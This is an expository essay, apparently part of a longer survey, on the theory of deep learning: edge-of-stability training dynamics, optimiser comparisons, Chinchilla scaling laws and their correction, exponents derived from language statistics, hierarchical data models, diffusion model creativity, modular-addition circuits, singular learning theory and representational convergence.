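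They called the rise progressive sharpening and the plateau the edge of stability. They found both in eleven small networks of different designs, in standard image networks with and without batch normalisation, and in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. When they cut the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0067 midway through training, the sharpness immediately began rising again and levelled off at the new limit of 300. Momentum, a common refinement in which each step also repeats a fraction $m$ of the previous one, changes the limit to $(2+2m)/\eta$, which is 380 for a learning rate of 0.01 and an $m$ of 0.9. At each setting they tried, the sharpness levelled off at the value given by the formula.

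An engineer could stay below the limit by taking very small steps, but training would then need many more of them. In one standard image network, the sharpness climbs from 6.3 to 2,228 if the steps are tiny. A learning rate low enough to remain stable throughout would need at least 16,622 steps, whereas a rate of 0.16 finished training in 329.

The exact rule applies only to full-batch training, which engineers almost never use. With small batches, the sharpness doesn't always settle, and nobody can calculate its value from the hyperparameters. But higher learning rates and smaller batches both keep it lower, so a similar effect seems to limit sharpness there too.

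### Why training doesn't blow up

The textbook calculation treats the loss as a bowl with the same curvature everywhere. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, worked out what happens when the curvature varies from place to place. We can picture training as movement along a valley that slopes down and gets narrower. At a distance $x$ up one of the walls, the loss is approximately:

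$$L = L_{\text{floor}} + \tfrac{1}{2}Sx^2$$

Both the height of the floor and the sharpness $S$ change along the valley. On the floor, $x$ is zero, so gradient descent moves only down the valley, towards larger $S$. On the wall, the loss is also lower where the valley is wider, so part of each step leads back towards smaller $S$. That part grows with the square of $x$. It comes from the third derivatives of the loss, so a quadratic approximation leaves it out.

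Let $y$ be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Each step then changes the swings and the sharpness roughly as follows:

$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}b\,x_t^2\right)$$

Here $a$ is the strength of progressive sharpening, and $b$ measures how strongly the swings reduce the sharpness. Suppose the learning rate is 0.02, $a$ is 50 and $b$ is 10,000. While the swings are tiny, the sharpness rises by 1 per step. Once it passes 100, the swings grow. When they reach 0.1, the two effects cancel, and at 0.2 the sharpness falls by 3 per step. It soon drops below 100, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again. Ecologists use equations of the same kind for predators and prey, whose numbers rise and fall in turn.

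Damian and colleagues proved, under conditions that they checked on standard networks, that the weights stay close to a simpler path, the one they would take if training minimised the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. The proof covers the case where only one direction has reached the limit. More often, several directions have reached it, and the swings along them affect one another and can become chaotic.

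Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by calculating only the average path. Swings to one side cancel swings to the other, but their squares do not cancel, so on average they leave a steady push towards lower sharpness. With one unstable direction, the average path follows:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

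The first term is ordinary gradient descent with very small steps. In the second, $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the swings. Only one value of $\sigma^2$ makes the push exactly cancel progressive sharpening and hold the sharpness at $2/\eta$, so it doesn't need to be fitted. Climate modellers also represent the average effect of eddies they can't follow individually, but they usually have to tune its strength.

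Cohen, Damian and colleagues compared these average paths, which they call central flows, with real training in six architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers. The weights calculated from the flows generally stayed close to the real ones throughout long runs. The flows also gave the smoothed loss curve and the size of the swings. The usual approximation, which assumes infinitely small steps, drifted from the real path soon after the sharpness reached its limit.

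They derived similar equations for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. RMSProp is known for adapting its step sizes to the local curvature. According to the equations, it also leads training into flatter regions, where longer steps are safe, and this effect is crucial to its speed.

The derivation of central flows is informal, and the evidence for it is experimental. The analysis covers only full-batch training without momentum, and it is less accurate at high learning rates and in networks that set negative values to zero, as many do. Calculating a central flow takes so much computation that the team could test the method only on small networks, so it can help explain training but can't replace it.

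### Why the sharpness rises

Both theories assume progressive sharpening. The two-weight linear network, whose output is its input times $vw$, hints at the cause. If both weights start out small and equal and the correct strength is 3, the sharpness begins near 3, dips to 1.5 halfway through and ends at 6. Each weight multiplies the other, so as one grows, a small change in the other changes the output more, and the loss curves more steeply. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues saw a similar brief dip at the start of training in real networks.

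Theorists have proved that the sharpness rises in several other simple cases. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists proofs for two-layer linear networks, and *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) adds one for a tiny nonlinear classifier with carefully chosen starting weights. For realistic networks, the only evidence is from measurements. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that the sharpness rises more with more data, more layers and larger batches. It doesn't rise at all in the limit of very wide, lazy networks, which suggests a connection with feature learning. Simon and colleagues' open problems include what causes progressive sharpening and why keeping the sharpness low sometimes improves performance on new data.

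### What makes one optimiser better than another

Theorists can explain some facts about optimisers. For example, if an engineer doubles both the batch size and the learning rate and takes half as many steps, plain gradient descent follows nearly the same path. This is because two short steps from nearly the same place add up to one step of twice the length, based on both batches. Simon and colleagues report that theorists derived this rule by treating the randomness of the batches as continuous noise. For Adam, the same method gives a learning rate that should grow with the square root of the batch size, so batches 16 times as large need a learning rate only 4 times as high.

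It is harder to explain why Adam does so much better than plain gradient descent on language. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, traced much of Adam's advantage to rare words. A word that appears once in every 100,000 words has very little influence on the average gradient, so plain gradient descent learns it slowly. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which makes up for much of the difference. If this is the cause, Adam should also have an advantage outside language wherever a few classes are common and many are rare. They reproduced the effect in image classifiers and linear models. They also proved that, for training with tiny steps, gradient descent is slow on rare classes while a method that uses only the sign of each gradient is not.

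Muon goes further by treating a layer's weights as a matrix and making each step about equally large in all of the matrix's independent directions. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) extends the account based on rare items to Muon. On a task that required knowledge of common and rare classes, Muon and Adam both did well on the common classes, but Muon did better on the rare ones.

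Two papers from June 2026 offer other explanations. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) explains Muon's advantage in terms of curvature and proves that Muon reaches a lower loss than plain gradient descent on a particular quadratic. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) notes that gradient descent slows down near its target because the gradient shrinks, while Muon need not slow down. Muon is therefore fast early in training, but it can overshoot later unless engineers lower its learning rate carefully.

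These accounts could all be partly right, but none of them lets an engineer calculate which optimiser will perform better. The answer also depends on how the optimisers are compared. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, on two language models and two image networks. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data. When they were compared by training time, AdamW did better on the language models, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of that time. Poor tuning also hurt Muon more. With a single randomly chosen setting, it fell 13.66% short on a measure of the whole training curve, compared with 7.52% for AdamW.

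### A formula for the loss

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss at the end of training depends on the scale of training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss of language models falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of text and the amount of computation. Under a power law, every tenfold increase lowers the loss by the same percentage. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The number of layers and their width made little difference as long as the total number of weights stayed the same.

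Kaplan and colleagues also used the laws to work out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training text. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens, so a larger network must be trained on less text. They concluded that with ten times the computation, the network should be 5.4 times as large and the text only 1.9 times as long. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits this advice with the development of very large networks such as GPT-3.

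Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion. They trained more than 400 networks with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and found that network and text should grow at the same rate. One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the final losses:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training text.

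According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), later researchers traced most of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to practical details. One was that Kaplan and colleagues had left some of the weights out of their count. Others concerned the compute used by the network's last layer, how gradually the learning rate rose at the start of training, and how the optimiser's settings changed with network size. The exponent of a power law can depend on such choices even when the law fits the data closely.

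Hoffmann and colleagues had also made a mistake in their fit. Their formula implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per weight, although their other two methods supported 20, the ratio they used for their large network, Chinchilla. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph whose colours encoded the losses. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also made the text term about 13% too large for a typical dataset. The published margin of error on the best way to divide the computation was so small that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

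With the corrected constants, the formula is:

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974, which means that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. The same computation could have paid for other combinations:

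| Weights | Tokens | Computation | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | As for Chinchilla | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | As for Chinchilla | 1.992 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 times as much | 1.886 |

The two finite-size terms are nearly equal for Chinchilla, as expected for a model close to the best ratio of parameters to data. A hundred times as much computation would cut their contribution to the loss by more than half, but most of the loss is $E$, which more computation does not reduce.

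The corrected constants are still uncertain. The standard error of $B$ is 1,293, more than half of $B$, because a larger $B$ with a larger $\beta$ fits almost as well. The fitting program also needs thousands of starting guesses, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the choice of these guesses is entirely heuristic.

This matters little for choosing a ratio of text to weights. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* confirms that Hoffmann and colleagues' advice holds when their data are altered in various ways. Predicting the loss is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the smaller training runs and used it to predict the larger ones. The formula describes the full set of runs well, but its predictions got worse as the difference in computation between the smaller and larger runs grew.

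### Where the exponents might come from

Newton derived the exponent of 3/2 in Kepler's third law. The exponents of scaling laws don't appear to be simple fractions, and Simon and colleagues list several competing explanations for them.

The first is based on the dimension of the data. A photograph consists of many thousands of numbers, but realistic photographs may vary in far fewer independent ways. If a network learns by interpolating between examples, its error depends on how close together they are. Halving the distance between them takes 4 times as many examples in two dimensions and about a million times as many in 20. High-dimensional data would therefore give small exponents, meaning that error falls slowly as examples are added.

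Another explanation treats knowledge as a long list of separate skills, which the network learns in order of how often they are needed. Suppose the $k$-th skill is needed with frequency proportional to $1/k^{1.35}$. After the network has learned the first $n$ skills, the combined frequency of the rest is proportional to $1/n^{0.35}$, so doubling the number of learned skills removes about 22% of the remaining loss. The loss falls smoothly even if the network learns each skill suddenly, because it is a sum over many skills.

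A network may also represent more features than a layer has units, in which case the features overlap and interfere with one another. Two random directions in a layer of width $m$ have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so doubling the width halves the interference. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of weights grows as the cube of the width, and the exponent for network size would be 1/3. The corrected value of $\alpha$ is 0.348, with a standard error of 0.02. The match is suggestive, but it is easy to match a single number with a theory developed after the measurement.

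Finally, the exponents may depend on the optimiser and the architecture as well as the data. Plain gradient descent learns rare words much more slowly than Adam does, so the two could approach the same final loss along different curves. If the exponents depend mainly on such effects, a theory of the data alone can't predict them.

All of these explanations can account for a power law, so observing one doesn't help to choose between them. A theory would have to predict the right exponent for more than one dataset without being adjusted for each.

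### Exponents calculated from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues have come closest to doing this in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026). They consider the case in which the amount of training text is the only limit on performance, and propose that more text lets a network use words further back.

The argument needs two measurements. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the preceding context grows. With $n$ tokens of context, the uncertainty that further context could remove is proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. For tokens $n$ positions apart, the correlation is proportional to $n^{-\rho}$.

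In a sample of $P$ tokens, random noise of about $1/\sqrt{P}$ hides any weaker correlation. A network can therefore learn from correlations only up to the distance $n^*$ at which the two are equal:

$$(n^*)^{-\rho} = P^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n^* = P^{1/(2\rho)}$$

If the network makes good use of everything within that distance, its remaining loss is the uncertainty at $n^*$:

$$L - L_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\rho)}$$

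Here $L_\infty$ is the loss with unlimited text. Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma$ and $\rho$ for TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability exponent $\gamma$ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent $\rho$ | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted scaling exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
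| Removable loss eliminated by ten times as much text | 35% | 28% |

They then trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each text. The losses fell at about the predicted rates, and for most of the ranges they fitted, the measured and predicted exponents agreed within their margins of error. A stricter test used the loss at each context length separately. These curves look quite different, but the theory gives a way to rescale them so that they should coincide. The rescaled curves did coincide, and the match got visibly worse when the exponents were changed by more than their margins of error. For one network, though, the curves coincided best with a smaller $\rho$.

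The prediction has no constants fitted to the scaling curve, but it does rely on measurements from trained networks. Most long passages occur only once, so nobody can measure $\gamma$ by counting, and Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the networks' losses. Different architectures gave nearly the same value, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. The theory also assumes that networks learn quickly within the usable distance. The team found evidence for this in their transformers, but expects it to be false for shallow networks and kernel methods.

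The tests were small, and the usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas current language models train on trillions of tokens and can take in over 100,000 at once. In WikiText the correlations fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent might change with more data. The corrected Chinchilla exponent for text, 0.366, is about twice the predicted values, but it comes from different text and a scale at which the theory is untested.

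Cagnetta and colleagues also mention a result that counts against explaining every exponent this way. In experiments with artificial data, such as random walks between connected points, other researchers found power laws in the loss even though the data contained no obvious power law. The theory also does not cover the exponent for network size.

### Loss and abilities

Even a perfect scaling law would predict only the loss, which is an average over every token in the test text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a certain kind of mathematical reasoning, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss then falls by only 0.0002. The standard error of $E$ alone is 0.03, or 150 times as much, so the loss would not depart noticeably from the law whether or not the network learned this reasoning.

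Performance on tasks with many steps is also hard to predict. If a network has to get 50 steps right in a row, it succeeds 0.5% of the time when each step is 90% reliable, 8% of the time at 95% and 61% of the time at 99%. A steady improvement on single steps therefore looks like a sudden jump on the whole task. An engineer can plot benchmark scores against loss for existing networks and extend the curve, but this relies on a second empirical fit. If all the existing networks score close to zero, that fit contains almost no information about when the score will rise sharply.

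Recent forecasts show how easily people misjudge what AI systems will be able to do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. In March 2025 he had extrapolated existing trends to estimate AI's abilities by the end of 2026. He judges that his forecasts were better than most, but that these estimates were too cautious. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18.

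This doesn't refute the scaling law, because Todd extrapolated trends in abilities rather than deriving them from the loss. He also correctly predicted that four sources of progress would continue: training on text, reinforcement learning, more computation while answering, and better software around the network. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues covers only the first. A company that can predict its next network's loss may still have little idea what that network will be able to do, which is what regulators and safety researchers most want to know.

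### Two laws on the six tests

| Test | Edge of stability | Scaling laws |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation from a stated description | Mostly passes. The plateau follows from the update rule, but only if the sharpness rises, which theorists have to assume. | The fitted formula fails. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent for text from two measured properties and an assumption about learning speed. |
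| Prediction before measurement | Partly passes. Experimenters found the plateau first, but the theory then gave the average path, the smoothed loss and the size of the swings. | Partly passes. Fits to small runs predict the loss of larger ones, with errors that grow with the gap. |
| Correct answers about interventions | Passes for the learning rate and momentum in full-batch training | Passes for the amount of text and the size of the network, but a change of data or method requires a new fit |
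| A stated range of validity | Partly passes. The weak points are known, but no number shows in advance when the calculation will fail. | Fails. Nothing in the formula shows where it will stop working. |
| Scope across systems | Passes for many architectures, mostly small ones | The power-law form is widespread, but the constants are not |
| Use in place of trial and error | Little so far | Passes for dividing computation between network and text |

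Engineers use scaling laws far more than laws that are better understood, though nobody has fully explained them. Like tide tables before Newton, scaling laws are useful but local, because their constants have to be fitted to training runs that use the same kind of text and training.

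## What networks learn from their data

The constants in a scaling law depend on the training text, because some text is harder to learn from. Anything else that a theory of training might predict also depends on the data. For example, a network trained by gradient descent on correctly labeled photographs can learn to classify new ones, but not if the training labels are random. Even a complete theory of gradient descent would therefore explain only part of why deep learning works. A full explanation also needs a description of natural data, and theorists have made less progress on that.

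### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 shows why the data matter. If each input consists of three yes-or-no answers, there are 8 possible inputs and 256 ways to label them "yes" or "no". Suppose a learner is given the labels of six inputs and has to predict the other two. Four of the 256 labellings fit the six known labels. Whatever the learner predicts, both predictions are right under one of these four, one is right under two of them, and neither is right under the last, so on average half its predictions are right. The same counting works for any learner and any number of inputs.

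To label new examples better than chance, a learner must favour the labellings that actually occur. Orderly data alone aren't enough, because a lookup table that only stores its examples can't predict the labels of new ones. An explanation has to identify a property of natural data and show that training exploits it.

### What natural data have in common

One candidate is power-law statistics. The frequency of the $k$-th most common word in a text is roughly proportional to $1/k$, a pattern known as Zipf's law. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the 100 most common would make up about 46% of the text. Photographs have a similar property, because broad variations in brightness are much stronger than fine detail. Networks tend to learn strong patterns first, so these statistics help explain the order in which they learn. But they leave out most of what makes data learnable. For example, shuffling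 all the words in a book destroys its grammar without changing how often each word appears.

Another candidate is that only a few directions in the data matter. Suppose each input has 1,000 numbers, and the correct answer is the square of a weighted sum of them. A method with fixed features might have to estimate a coefficient for each of the 500,500 products of two of these numbers, including squares. A network that finds the right sum has to estimate only the sum's 1,000 weights, so it can learn from far fewer examples.

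Trained networks do seem to look for such directions. Simon and colleagues describe an empirical law about the first layer's weights, $W_1$:

$$W_1^\top W_1 \;\propto\; \text{average of } \nabla_x f(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)^\top$$

Here $\nabla_x f$ lists how fast the output changes with each input number, so according to the law the first layer amplifies the directions to which the output is most sensitive. In the example, every gradient points in the direction given by the weights of the same sum, so the first layer should keep that direction and little else. The law is inexact and only partly explained, but it often predicts the strongest directions well. A few directions are probably not enough for photographs, because different pixels matter when a cat moves to the other side of the picture.

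The third candidate is hierarchy. Sentences are made of phrases, which are made of words, and pictures contain objects made of parts. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists can sometimes describe images and text with the same hierarchical model.

### How many examples a hierarchy requires

Francesco Cagnetta and others introduced an idealised model of this kind, the random hierarchy model, in 2023. In a small version there are 8 classes and an alphabet of 8 symbols. Each class can be written as any of 4 pairs of symbols, each of those symbols as any of 4 pairs of lower-level symbols, and so on. Three rounds produce a string of 8 symbols. The rules are chosen at random and then fixed, and no two symbols share a pair, so the string always determines the class. There are 131,072 possible strings.

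A network can do better than memorising strings by learning which pairs stand for the same symbol. The four pairs for a symbol are interchangeable, so all four occur equally often with any given class. A network that detects these matching frequencies can replace each pair with its symbol. That leaves the same problem with a string half as long, and the network can repeat the process.

The number of examples it needs depends on when these similarities rise above chance. With $v$ symbols, $m$ pairs per symbol and $n_c$ classes, there are $n_c v m$ combinations of a pair and a class. In $P$ examples, each combination appears about $P/(n_c v m)$ times at a given position, and random variation changes that count by a fraction of about $\sqrt{n_c v m/P}$. The real differences between symbols are a fraction of about $\sqrt{v/m^{L-1}}$, where $L$ is the number of levels, because every level in between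 dilutes them. The two are equal when:

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

For the small version this is $8 \times 4^3 = 512$ examples, or 0.4% of all strings. With a fourth level there are 8.6 billion strings of 16 symbols each, but the network needs only 2,048 examples. When Cagnetta and his co-authors trained deep convolutional networks on such data, the networks needed about as many examples as the formula predicts. The number of examples that shallow networks needed grew with the total number of strings.

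This is a good explanation of why depth helps on hierarchical data. But the data it assumes are still far from English, where phrases vary in length, words have several meanings, and nobody knows what values to give $m$ and $L$.

### Predicting individual pictures

Theorists have had more success with one case of image generation, where they could use the training pictures themselves as the description of the data. A diffusion network learns to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

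It is puzzling that a network trained to remove noise from pictures can produce new ones. Given a noisy picture, the best possible estimate of the original is an average of the training pictures, with the closest ones counting most. As the noise decreases, one training picture dominates the average. A network that had learned its task perfectly would therefore only copy its training data.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explained the originality by what convolutional networks cannot do. They assumed locality, meaning that the network estimates each pixel from a small patch around it. They also assumed translation symmetry, meaning that it treats every position in the picture alike. The best estimate of a pixel under these two restrictions is:

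$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_p w_p\, c_p}{\sum_p w_p}, \qquad w_p = e^{-\|q - a p\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

Here $q$ is the noisy patch around the pixel, and $p$ runs over every patch of that size at any position in any training picture. The central pixel of $p$ is $c_p$, $\sigma$ is the noise level, and $a$ is the factor by which adding noise has dimmed the original. Different parts of the new picture can now converge to patches from different training pictures, so the result is a mosaic.

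Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of two pictures, one entirely black and one entirely white. A perfect learner could produce only those two. With 3 × 3-pixel patches, the formula allows any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Stripes two pixels wide and an enormous number of other patterns meet this condition.

They then started the formula and the trained networks from the same noise and compared the resulting pictures. They used two architectures and four collections of small images, showing digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces. The median $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96. The formula even reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Near the end of the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture develops into a leg regardless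 of how many legs are already there.

Kamb and Ganguli calibrated the patch size, which shrinks as the noise is removed, on the trained networks rather than deriving it. But they also tested an intervention. Networks normally detect the edge of a picture because the space beyond it is filled with zeros. When Kamb and Ganguli joined opposite edges instead, networks trained on digits produced something closer to texture, and so did the formula when it was adjusted in the same way.

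The theory works less well when its assumptions are false. One architecture can take in a whole picture at once, and on faces, where eyes and mouths are always in similar places, it evidently used position. A version of the formula without translation symmetry fitted it better. Many larger diffusion networks also contain attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture. For one such network, the theory's median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, while the formula that only copies scored 0.48. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a coherent object, and no theory yet explains how.

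### Addition on a clock

Researchers know how a few small trained networks compute their outputs. The best-studied case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, and Jeffares and van der Schaar consider it overstudied.

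Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights. The network turns each number into an angle, by representing $a$ as the sine and cosine of $2\pi k a/113$ for a few whole numbers $k$, called frequencies. It combines the sines and cosines of $a$ and $b$ using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, which adds the angles. It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score of roughly:

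$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. A single frequency would hardly separate that answer from some wrong ones. With $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network mainly used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights on these five, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is 8 too high scores only 1.4.

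The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The formula, with a fitted weight for each frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's lowered the loss on new sums. With the five frequencies removed, the network did no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

It also changed the account of grokking. The Fourier method grew gradually while the network still appeared only to memorise. Accuracy jumped later, after weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, had removed the memorised answers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives an example from a different architecture. Its networks were trained on so many wrong labels that they failed to generalise, and their accuracy was 0.40%. Idealised networks built from the wave patterns in their weights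 reached 95.8%.

### Deriving the Fourier method

Knowing what a network computes doesn't explain why training finds it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived much of the answer for two-layer networks. Their proofs mostly concern hidden units that square their input, for which the usefulness of waves is easy to see. If a unit adds $\cos(\omega a + \phi)$ and $\cos(\omega b + \phi)$ and squares the total, the result includes:

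$$2\cos(\omega a + \phi)\cos(\omega b + \phi) = \cos(\omega(a+b) + 2\phi) + \cos(\omega(a-b))$$

The first term on the right depends on $a + b$, as the network's output should. For the network to use this term, the unit's output weights should form a wave shifted by $2\phi$, twice the shift of its input weights. In trained networks, He and colleagues found this doubling, including in ones with the more common units that set negative values to zero. Most of the unwanted terms cancel across units because their shifts differ. With squaring units, false peaks remain at $a + a$ and $b + b$, but only half as high as the correct one.

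Each unit's random starting weights contain a mixture of all frequencies. He and colleagues proved that these frequencies compete during training. The frequency that starts out largest, and best aligned between the unit's input and output weights, grows fastest and comes to dominate, so the starting weights determine which frequency each unit ends up with. Most of the analysis assumes small starting weights and training on every possible sum, so there are no unseen sums on which to test generalisation. They give a separate three-stage account of grokking, in which the network first memorises and weight decay then drives generalisation.

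Some theorists want a deeper explanation of why waves appear in the weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier theoretical work assumed waves were relevant by analysing the weights as waves from the outset. It tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data instead.

How easily researchers can recognise a network's method depends on how they describe its weights. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular *multiplication* add exponents, using the familiar method for addition. On a clock with 7 hours, every number except zero is a power of 3, so multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. The method is visible when the weights are analysed in terms of exponents. Earlier analyses used the wrong kind of frequency, so the networks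 seemed to use every frequency at once, and researchers concluded that the method was different and harder to interpret.

But even this result has limits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that different hyperparameters can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. One-layer transformers also use far fewer frequencies than plain networks.

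### The size of the low-loss region

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, offers a more general account of why training tends to reach some solutions rather than others. It considers the set of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best. As $\epsilon$ gets smaller, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$. The exponent $\lambda$, called the learning coefficient, measures how precisely the weights have to be set.

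The one-weight network's loss, $(2w-10)^2$, is below $\epsilon$ only when $w$ is within $\sqrt{\epsilon}/2$ of 5, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. In an ordinary statistical model, each additional weight adds 1/2. But in the two-weight linear network, if the correct strength is 3, any two weights whose product is 3 fit perfectly, so the low-loss region is a thin strip along a curve. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the strip gets narrower but not shorter, so $\lambda$ is still 1/2 and the two weights count as one. Large networks contain many such redundancies, so $\lambda$ can be far smaller than half the number of weights.

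Watanabe's main result concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, which keeps every weight setting in play and gives more credit to those that fit the data better. With $n$ examples, it concentrates on the region with the lowest value of:

$$F \approx n L + \lambda \ln n$$

$L$ is the lowest average training loss in the region. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a $\lambda$ of 20, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.10 and a $\lambda$ of 100. With 10,000 examples, the complicated solution's better fit counts 100 in its favor and its extra complexity counts 737 against it, so learning favors the simple solution. Above about 91,000 examples, learning favors the complicated one. The theory makes Wilson's argument about volume precise, and it predicts that learning can proceed in sudden stages.

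Researchers test the theory by estimating $\lambda$ from random movements of the weights around a trained network. In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and others estimated $\lambda$ throughout the training of a small language model and used the points where it levelled off to divide training into stages. Most of these stages matched visible changes in what the network could do, such as moving from pairs of words to longer phrases. In 2025, Einar Urdshals and others found that estimates of $\lambda$ closely tracked how far the networks in Pythia, a family of open language models, could be compressed.

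Both results suggest that $\lambda$ measures something real. But gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, and the formula is exact only in the limit of unlimited data. Estimating $\lambda$ also requires a trained or partly trained network. And $\lambda$ measures how complicated a solution is but doesn't show what the network has learned.

### Do networks converge on the same features?

If every network learned something different, each would need its own theory. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks also represented pictures more similarly to one another. They proposed that this happens because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a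 few.

One study compared vision networks with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision network and the ten captions most similar to the picture's own according to a language model. It then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. Better language models agreed more with vision networks.

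Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the conclusion depends on the measure. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the examples give wider networks higher scores even when there is no real similarity, because unrelated data can look alike when each example is represented by more numbers than there are examples. Deeper networks also score higher because they have more pairs of layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity arose by chance.

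After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. For one common measure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. So the networks became more alike in which examples they place close together, but there was little evidence that their overall arrangements were becoming alike.

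Even the agreement about neighbours is fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of neighbours that vision and language networks had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8% when the comparison set grew from 1,024 pictures to 15 million. In the small set, the nearest picture to a car may be any other vehicle. In the large one, a vision network's nearest match is a car in the same pose, while a language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

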